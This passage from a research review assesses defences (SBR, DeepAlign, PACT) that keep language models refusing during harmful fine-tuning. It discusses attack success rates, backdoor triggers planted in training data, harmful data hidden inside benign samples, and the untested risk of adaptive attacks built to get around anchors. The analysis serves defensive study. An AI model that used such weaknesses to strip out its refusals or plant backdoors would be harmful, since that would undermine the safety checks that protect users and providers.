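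Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found DeepAlign much less reliable in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with 10% harmful data. On the StrongREJECT prompts, the attack success rate was 61.3% with DeepAlign and 81.5% without a defence. On Qwen2.5-7B, DeepAlign held the rate to 10.9%, but mathematics accuracy was 56.0%, slightly below its value before training, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 81.7%. These runs used five times as many examples as Lu and colleagues did, a different source of harmful data, a higher learning rate and a different judge, so they don't contradict the score of 20.7 in the table, but they do show how much a defence's performance can change between settings.

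DeepAlign's effectiveness also depends on how the training data is arranged. An, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested it on three models in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*. When the harmful examples stood alone, DeepAlign cut the attack success rate on one benchmark from around 90% to between 10% and 25%. When the harmful material was mixed into the training data less obviously, the rate under DeepAlign ranged from 20% to 83%, depending on the model and the customer's task. They attribute this weakness to DeepAlign's focus on the opening tokens, which assumes that harmful content will begin at a predictable place. Their own defence, which looks for harmful tokens anywhere in an answer, did better but still left a rate of 75% in the worst case.

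So constraining the output isn't enough by itself. Wang and colleagues also tested their own method, PACT, which preserves the model's confidence in about 50 tokens typical of refusals. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, under the attack that DeepAlign largely failed to stop, PACT held the rate to 1.0%, and mathematics accuracy matched that of ordinary fine-tuning.

PACT's ablation suggests one reason for the difference. Much of PACT's protection came from changing the reference it compares the model being fine-tuned with. The aligned model is less likely to refuse when its context contains a harmful request and part of a harmful answer, so it can be a poor reference in the middle of a harmful training example. When PACT also ran the aligned model without the request in its context, the attack success rate on another task fell from 18.9% to 6.7%. SBR avoids most of this problem because its anchors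 contain a harmful prompt but no part of a harmful answer.

### Counting what the anchors fix

Lu and colleagues argue against other defences partly by counting guarded directions, and the same argument applies to SBR. Eight anchors fix 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers, while the rank-16 LoRA in their experiments has about 42 million trainable parameters. If each fixed number removes one dimension, more than 99.9% of the dimensions remain free. The penalty therefore doesn't rule out weights that reproduce all eight stored states and still give harmful answers to other prompts.

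The count doesn't prove that training will find such weights, or even that they exist. In the toy model whose weights have to add up to 3, fixing a single number, the sum, blocks every harmful setting. SBR's results also suggest that the number of constrained dimensions matters little, because one anchor, which fixes 4,096 numbers, protected the model about as well as eight anchors did. This counts against the general form of the redundancy argument, which predicts that such a small constraint will fail. For SBR, the important question is whether holding the final hidden state in place on a few harmful prompts also holds it in place on the others.

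A single weight matrix shows how that could happen. Suppose an anchor prompt gives the matrix the input (1, 0) and another harmful prompt gives it (0.8, 0.6). Changes to the matrix that preserve the anchor's output can act only on the second coordinate. A change of norm 1 can then move the other prompt's output by at most 0.6, compared with 1 without the anchor. If the other prompt's input were (0.995, 0.1), the limit would be 0.1, and training would have to change the matrix ten times as much as it would without the anchor to get the same effect. An anchor thus makes it harder to change the model's response to similar prompts, but impossible only if the inputs coincide.

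### Whether harmful prompts cluster

Lu and colleagues reply that harmful prompts have similar final hidden states. They measured how far the final hidden states of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts were from that of one anchor prompt, a question about making a bomb. The mean squared distance was 2.5 for the harmful prompts and 6.8 for the harmless ones. They infer that the anchor is in the middle of a compact harmful cluster, and that holding its hidden state fixed stabilises the whole cluster while leaving the hidden states of ordinary prompts free to change.

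The cluster is less compact than these figures imply. If we take square roots, a typical harmful prompt is about 60% as far from the anchor as a typical harmless one. The harmless prompts were also all sentences to label as positive or negative, so they differ from the harmful questions in form and in the kind of answer they call for, as well as in content. The final hidden state determines the next token, so prompts that the model answers with the same opening word should lie fairly close together anyway. A better comparison would use harmless questions in the same style as the harmful ones, such as how to kill weeds.

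Another gap in Lu and colleagues' reply is that it appeals to continuity, the principle that similar inputs to a network give similar outputs, but relies on distances measured between the network's outputs, which training can change. Two prompts can produce similar final states in the aligned model and still have very different representations in the earlier layers, in which case training can separate them. The harmful prompts still clustered around the anchor after harmful fine-tuning with SBR, but that run doesn't show that training couldn't separate them.

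Lu and colleagues' backdoor test provides better support. In the training data, half the harmful prompts were paired with refusals, and the other half had a trigger added and were paired with harmful answers. A model could learn this pattern perfectly and still refuse every anchor, because the anchors don't contain the trigger. Without a defence, the harmful score was 3.2 on prompts without the trigger and 65.7 on prompts with it. SBR lowered the score on triggered prompts to 4.7. The protection therefore extended to prompts that the penalty didn't cover, even though training pushed the model to treat them differently.

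This result may not hold for backdoors built in other ways. DeepAlign also did fairly well in the same test, with a score of 16.9. An and colleagues did not test SBR, but when they built backdoors in another way, harmful answers returned on 64% to 81% of triggered prompts despite DeepAlign.

Lee and colleagues provide independent evidence that an aligned model's hidden states for different harmful prompts have something in common. They took a model that had stopped refusing and replaced a late hidden state with one that the aligned model had produced for a different prompt. The model refused again if that other prompt was harmful, but not if it was harmless. However, they repeated the replacement for every token of the answer, which is a much stronger intervention than SBR's.

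### One state, one token

SBR directly protects only the first token of an answer. Each stored state belongs to the last token of an anchor prompt, and the model uses it to choose the answer's first token. These models are standard transformers, in which later tokens draw on the hidden states that enter each layer but not on the final layer's output. So even if SBR held an anchor's state exactly in place, the penalty wouldn't determine the second token or any after it.

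The opening token alone is weak evidence of whether a model will refuse, because "I" can begin either "I cannot" or "I can". SBR presumably works as well as it does because a model that has begun a refusal usually completes it, as the first-tokens finding showed even for a base model. The training that protects the first token may also preserve other parts of refusal, since the same weights compute every token. But the penalty enforces neither effect, so SBR depends on the shallowness of alignment as well as on the bottleneck at the final layer. Lu and colleagues do not report how the probabilities of later tokens change under SBR, which would show how far its protection extends.

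### What remains untested

The most important missing test is training designed to get around SBR. All the attacks in the paper used data prepared without regard to the anchors, so they show that SBR withstands ordinary harmful training but don't rule out an attack that would defeat it. Lee and colleagues recommend testing every such defence against attackers who know how it works. They point out that defences against manipulated inputs to image classifiers and similar systems looked sound until researchers designed attacks specifically for them. Keeping the anchors secret might help a provider, but the general method is public.

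The SBR tests also covered a narrow range of ordinary attacks, with at most 30% harmful data, a low learning rate, a single LoRA rank and models of up to eight billion weights. The harmful training data and test prompts came from the same dataset, and several anchors cover the same subjects as the paper's sample attack prompts, such as bombs, poison and theft. That similarity can't fully explain the result, since SBR worked with a single random anchor, but a test on an unrelated set of harmful requests would be more convincing. Lu and colleagues also didn't measure whether SBR makes a model refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. They expect SBR to interfere little with ordinary tasks because they think refusal uses largely separate directions. The task scores are better evidence of low interference than the argument about directions, because Ponkshe and colleagues found that hidden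 states for harmful and mathematical prompts overlap.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that SBR can only preserve refusals a model already has, and that it does nothing against prompts that trick a model into complying without any fine-tuning. Their experiments support only the claim that SBR preserved refusal under the kinds of training they tried, but their summary for the ICML 2026 conference says that, with SBR, the model "remains safe no matter how its internal settings are altered". As of early December 2026, no replication or independent test of SBR appears to have been published.

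The claim also applies only to fine-tuning services, because SBR is a term in the training loss and does not protect released weights. Zloczower and colleagues excluded such components, which require the provider to control later training, from their study of open-weight defences. SBR was not among their fifteen defences, so the 72 longer attacks are no evidence for or against it.
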